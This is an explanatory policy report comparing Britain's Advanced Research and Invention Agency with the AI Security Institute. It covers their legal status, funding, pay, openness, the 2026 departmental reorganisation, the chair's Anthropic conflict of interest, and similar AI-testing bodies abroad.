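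Much of ARIA's freedom comes from DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), which the Treasury approved but which is not law and gives neither side any legal rights. In it, the department promised ARIA "maximum autonomy" over its choice of research. ARIA decides which programmes to run, and controls the timing and content of what it publishes about its funding. Its communications are supposed to be free of "political restriction or interference". DSIT could propose changes to the agreement, and did so about two months after publishing it, when it added a sentence about climate targets, as DSIT's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency framework agreement* (2023) records. DSIT stated in the new sentence that ARIA's freedoms were unaffected.

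AISI's leaders have no such promise about publishing test results. Ministers could make one at any time without passing an Act or moving the institute out of the Cabinet Office. It would be no more binding than ARIA's, but a minister who broke it would be under pressure to explain why.

Ministers cannot use their power to dissolve ARIA until 24 February 2032, ten years after the Act that created it became law. Closing it sooner would require a new Act. After that date, a secretary of state can dissolve it by regulations, but must first consult ARIA and win a vote in each House of Parliament.

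The limit does not protect ARIA's income either. A minister who could not abolish ARIA might still cut its grant to very little, although the courts might object if this was plainly a way round the Act. No government has tried, so nobody knows how much the ten-year limit would protect ARIA. DSIT scheduled the first formal review of ARIA for 2032, the year the limit expires.

### From announcement to first programme

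ARIA took about three years to get from a public announcement to its first research programme. The explanatory notes to the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* trace the idea further back, to briefing notes for the Queen's Speech of December 2019, in which the government promised long-term money for "visionary high-risk, high-payoff" ideas. In July 2020 ministers said they would invest £800 million in a new funding body.

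| Date | Step | Months since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Ministers announce ARIA | – |
| March 2021 | Government introduces the Bill | ½ |
| 24 February 2022 | The Bill becomes an Act | 12 |
| 25 January 2023 | ARIA comes into legal existence | 23 |
| Spring 2024 | ARIA invites applications for its first programmes | About 37 |

Parliament accounts for only about a year of this delay. ARIA did not legally exist until eleven months after the Act, partly because the government's first choice as chief executive, Peter Highnam of the American defence research agency DARPA, withdrew before he started. ARIA then spent more than a year working out what to fund and recruiting its programme directors, the scientists who design and manage its research. A directorate with the same task would also have needed time to find them.

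The year in Parliament would still have been a serious problem for AISI. Rishi Sunak opened the institute in November 2023 and called an election the following May. A Bill that took as long as ARIA's would not have passed before Parliament was dissolved, when unfinished Bills are lost. Boris Johnson's government had a large majority when it introduced the ARIA Bill, and an election was not due for more than three years. It was also in less of a hurry. *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2021), the UK government's policy statement on the Bill, describes the agency as a complement to UK Research and Innovation, which already funded most public research, whereas in 2023 Britain had no other public body testing unreleased AI models.

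### Money and pay

Parliament's spending limit for ARIA in 2025–26 was £183.9 million, nearly three times AISI's £66 million. ARIA spent £152.3 million of it, up from £30.7 million the year before. It had 86 staff at the end of March 2026, less than half as many as AISI, because most of its money goes to other people's research. Research and development made up 84% of its spending that year, and staff cost £10.4 million.

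ARIA does not try to spend up to its limit. Its programme directors can stop a project that is going badly and put the money elsewhere, so the agency accepts that some of its budget will be left over. It reported how much was left, and why, in its accounts.

DSIT also agreed to ask for less paperwork. Departments normally require a separate business case for each large project, but ARIA needed only one for its entire first multi-year budget. Public bodies usually also need permission for "novel" or "contentious" spending. DSIT accepted that this rule should not apply to ARIA's research, because ARIA was created to fund novel research.

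The Treasury gave ARIA a freedom over pay that AISI lacks. In September 2022 the chancellor agreed that pay for 24 senior posts could exceed the usual limits for ten years. Four were executive posts, and the rest were for programme managers, scientists and heads of units. Kathleen Fisher, who became chief executive in February 2026, has a salary of £380,000 to £385,000, and her performance pay for a full year would be £40,000 to £45,000. The top of the advertised salary range for AISI's director was £162,500.

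Below the most senior posts, the difference in pay is much smaller. The median employee at ARIA received £92,925 in 2025–26, and a quarter of staff received more than £140,000. AISI offers technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000. ARIA's basic employer pension contribution is 5% of salary, against 28.97% of base salary at AISI, so an AISI researcher on £145,000 may have a better total package than someone on £140,000 at ARIA. ARIA's freedom to set pay mostly helps it compete for a small number of very senior people, whereas AISI needs dozens of engineers whom AI companies also want.

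The Treasury granted ARIA this freedom, which did not come automatically with a separate legal identity. The secretary of state still has to consent to ARIA's pay. Ministers could ask for similar exemptions for AISI, though other departments would probably demand them too.

### Openness and procurement

ARIA is more independent than AISI, but the public has fewer rights to see ARIA's documents. The Freedom of Information Act covers AISI, with wide exemptions, but not ARIA. Departments must still answer requests about ARIA from their own files, though DSIT agreed that ARIA need not supply anything extra to help them.

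In other ways ARIA is easier to examine. It has to send Parliament an annual report and audited accounts, and it publishes the names of those it funds, except where national security prevents this. It also publishes its board members' interests and its staff turnover, which was 17.3% in 2025–26, including people whose fixed terms or secondments had ended. But an outsider has little chance of obtaining a particular email from ARIA. At least in theory, they are more likely to obtain one from AISI, which has to publish less about how it is run.

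Ministers also designed ARIA to be exempt from the procurement regulations of the time, so that it could buy research equipment and services much as a private company would. Parliament has since replaced those regulations with the Procurement Act 2023. ARIA still uses competitions for its larger purchases. Its list of planned contracts (ARIA, 2026) includes a competition worth £8.3 million for partners in a brain technology programme, and a direct award of £35,000 for meeting transcription software. AISI buys through its department, which must follow the 2023 Act, but the Act has exemptions for some research services and for national security.

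| | ARIA | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up time | 23 months from announcement to legal existence; about 37 to first programmes | About six months from taskforce funding to opening; 13 to first published results |
| Money in 2025–26 | £183.9 million limit; £152.3 million spent | £66 million allocated; actual spending not published |
| Pay freedom | 24 senior posts exempt from Treasury limits | Civil service pay plus a technical allowance |
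| Openness | Outside the Freedom of Information Act; publishes accounts and board interests | Covered by the Act, with wide exemptions; no separate accounts |
| Ministerial control | Ministers appoint the chair but can direct its work only for national security | Ministers can decide any part of its work |
| Ease of abolition | New Act needed until February 2032, then a vote in both Houses | A decision by the prime minister |

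### Why ministers treated the two differently

Ministers have good reasons to stay out of ARIA's work. Its projects take years and many will fail. A minister who had to defend each failure in the Commons would soon want safer projects, so the Act lets ARIA give particular weight to research with a high risk of failure. Ministers also lose little by staying out, because none of their immediate decisions depend on ARIA's results.

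Ministers need AISI's findings much sooner, ideally before a company releases a model, and some of the tests depend on secret information. Speed and secrecy are easier to arrange within a department than through a board that meets four times a year, as ARIA's did in 2025–26.

But the two bodies' work overlaps more than this suggests. ARIA funds research on AI safety, including a programme called Safeguarded AI and another on how AI agents can check and negotiate with one another securely. It signed a collaboration agreement with AISI in July 2025. It also has to guard secrets, and DSIT required it to use a vetted national security adviser and make one executive board member responsible for security. AISI gives grants for long-term research on keeping AI under human control, which a body like ARIA could fund as well as the Cabinet Office could.

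AISI arguably has a stronger claim than ARIA to a board of its own, because its results can embarrass companies that ministers want to attract. If an ARIA project fails, the agency has wasted some money, which Parliament expected to happen occasionally. Secrecy and the need for quick advice were reasons to keep AISI close to ministers, but the shortage of time in 2023 probably mattered more.

### What the 2026 reorganisation changed for ARIA

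The break-up of DSIT gave ARIA a new sponsoring department but changed little else about it. The government did not mention ARIA in its July fact sheet on the reorganisation. By September the sponsor was the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, as the department's science minister, Chris McDonald, confirmed to the Commons science committee. This is ARIA's third sponsor in less than four years. The old business department issued ARIA's first spending letter in January 2023, and DSIT took over the following month.

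The main thing left to change is the framework document, which still names DSIT's permanent secretary as the official responsible for ARIA's grant. The document was already out of date. DSIT had committed to reviewing it by January 2026, but in July ARIA still listed the February 2023 version as current.

AISI and ARIA now have different senior ministers, so a disagreement between them about AI safety research would have to go to two departments. Their 2025 agreement may matter more now than it did when both came under DSIT.

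### The chair's job at Anthropic

ARIA is a statutory body, but it still faced a dispute over a conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, a technology investor and former adviser to the prime minister on AI, had chaired the agency from the start, and ministers had reappointed him in 2025 for a term ending in August 2030. In the summer of 2026, he accepted a job at Anthropic.

Officials learned of his plans on 31 July, according to a letter from McDonald (2026). They used the general code of conduct for board members of public bodies to consider whether he could do both jobs. In August they agreed that he could, provided he stayed out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use ARIA's information to help the company. The department's interim permanent secretary approved the arrangement.

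The job became public on 2 September. Two days later, Chi Onwurah wrote to the AI minister on behalf of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, saying that it created "a clear conflict of interest". She described it as a global lobbying role and pointed out that much of the research ARIA funds involves AI. She asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having the person leave the room.

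Clifford decided to resign on 6 September. He said in a post the next day that he did not want the new job to become "a distraction" from ARIA's work (quoted in Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). Onwurah said questions remained.

McDonald agreed that Clifford could stay until 6 November while the department began looking for a successor and set stricter terms for those two months. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald also asked officials to review how the new department handled conflicts of interest. He did not say what sort of conflict would have ruled Clifford out.

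The Act already allowed ministers to make regulations on how ARIA handles its members' conflicts of interest, and to remove Clifford themselves. McDonald's letter mentions neither power. Officials had instead approved a private arrangement, which ended four days after people outside government learned of the job. The pressure came from a select committee, which can ask ministers the same questions about AISI.

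ARIA's published register of interests gives outsiders more information than DSIT gave MPs in 2023 about Ian Hogarth's investments. A register helps people notice a conflict of interest, but someone still has to decide whether the person with the conflict can stay in the role. An independent AISI would face that decision often, because people who understand frontier AI well enough to govern the institute have often worked for the companies it tests or invested in them. One of ARIA's non-executives is the chief AI officer of Isomorphic Labs, which belongs to Google's parent company. That connection matters less for ARIA, which funds research, than it would for a body that tests Google's models.

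### Four bodies with closer tasks

ARIA does not test AI models for the government. Four other bodies do work more like AISI's, and their legal status varies widely.

The National Cyber Security Centre helps British organisations protect their computer systems, and works with AISI on the dangers that AI poses to them. It opened in 2016 as part of GCHQ. No Act established it separately, so its statutory basis is the Intelligence Services Act 1994, which put GCHQ on a legal footing under a secretary of state, in practice the foreign secretary, and made advice on protecting information one of GCHQ's functions. A government could therefore rename the centre or merge it with another team, but would need Parliament to take that function away from GCHQ. The centre advises companies but leaves fines to regulators, because it has no power to impose them. Its name and status did not change in the July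 2026 reorganisation. Its role may grow under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require more organisations to report serious incidents to it. Ministers could have put AISI in GCHQ too, which would have given it excellent access to secrets. But GCHQ is outside the Freedom of Information Act, and AISI might have found it harder to publish research and work with foreign academics.

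The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the closest match to AISI in both form and history. The Commerce Department announced it as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same week that AISI opened. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has a basis in statute, but no Act of Congress created the centre. Members of Congress have introduced bills to put it into law since 2024. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it in June 2025, less than four months after Kyle renamed AISI, and like Kyle he dropped the word "safety". He kept its work on cyber, biological and chemical risks, and told it to assess foreign AI systems and oppose foreign rules that he thought would burden American companies. By November 2026 its officials were informally reporting to the White House. Like AISI, the centre cannot compel a developer to supply a model.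 The American government could make these changes without new legislation, just as British ministers could with AISI.

The EU AI Office has much stronger powers than AISI, although it too is part of a larger organisation and has no legal existence of its own. AISI could therefore have similar powers without leaving its department. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the office by a decision of January 2024. The EU's AI Act, passed later that year, makes the Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose AI models, and the office does this work. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and ask for access to it, including its source code. It can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers' duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement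 powers a year later, so Michelle Donelan's forecast in 2023 of a two- or three-year wait was about right. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to widen its remit to cover more of the products that developers build on their own models.

South Korea's AI Safety Institute started work first and gained a statutory basis later, the sequence that Kyle promised for AISI. The science ministry opened it in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded laboratory with its own legal identity, so it didn't have to wait for a law. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act a month later, and the institute gained its statutory basis when the Act took effect in January 2026. Its tasks include studying AI risks, developing ways to evaluate them and working with institutes abroad. The science minister holds the power to investigate companies and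 order them to correct breaches, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. The Korean law protects the institute less than ARIA's Act protects ARIA, because it lets the minister run a safety institute but doesn't require it. A future minister might be able to close the institute without asking the National Assembly.
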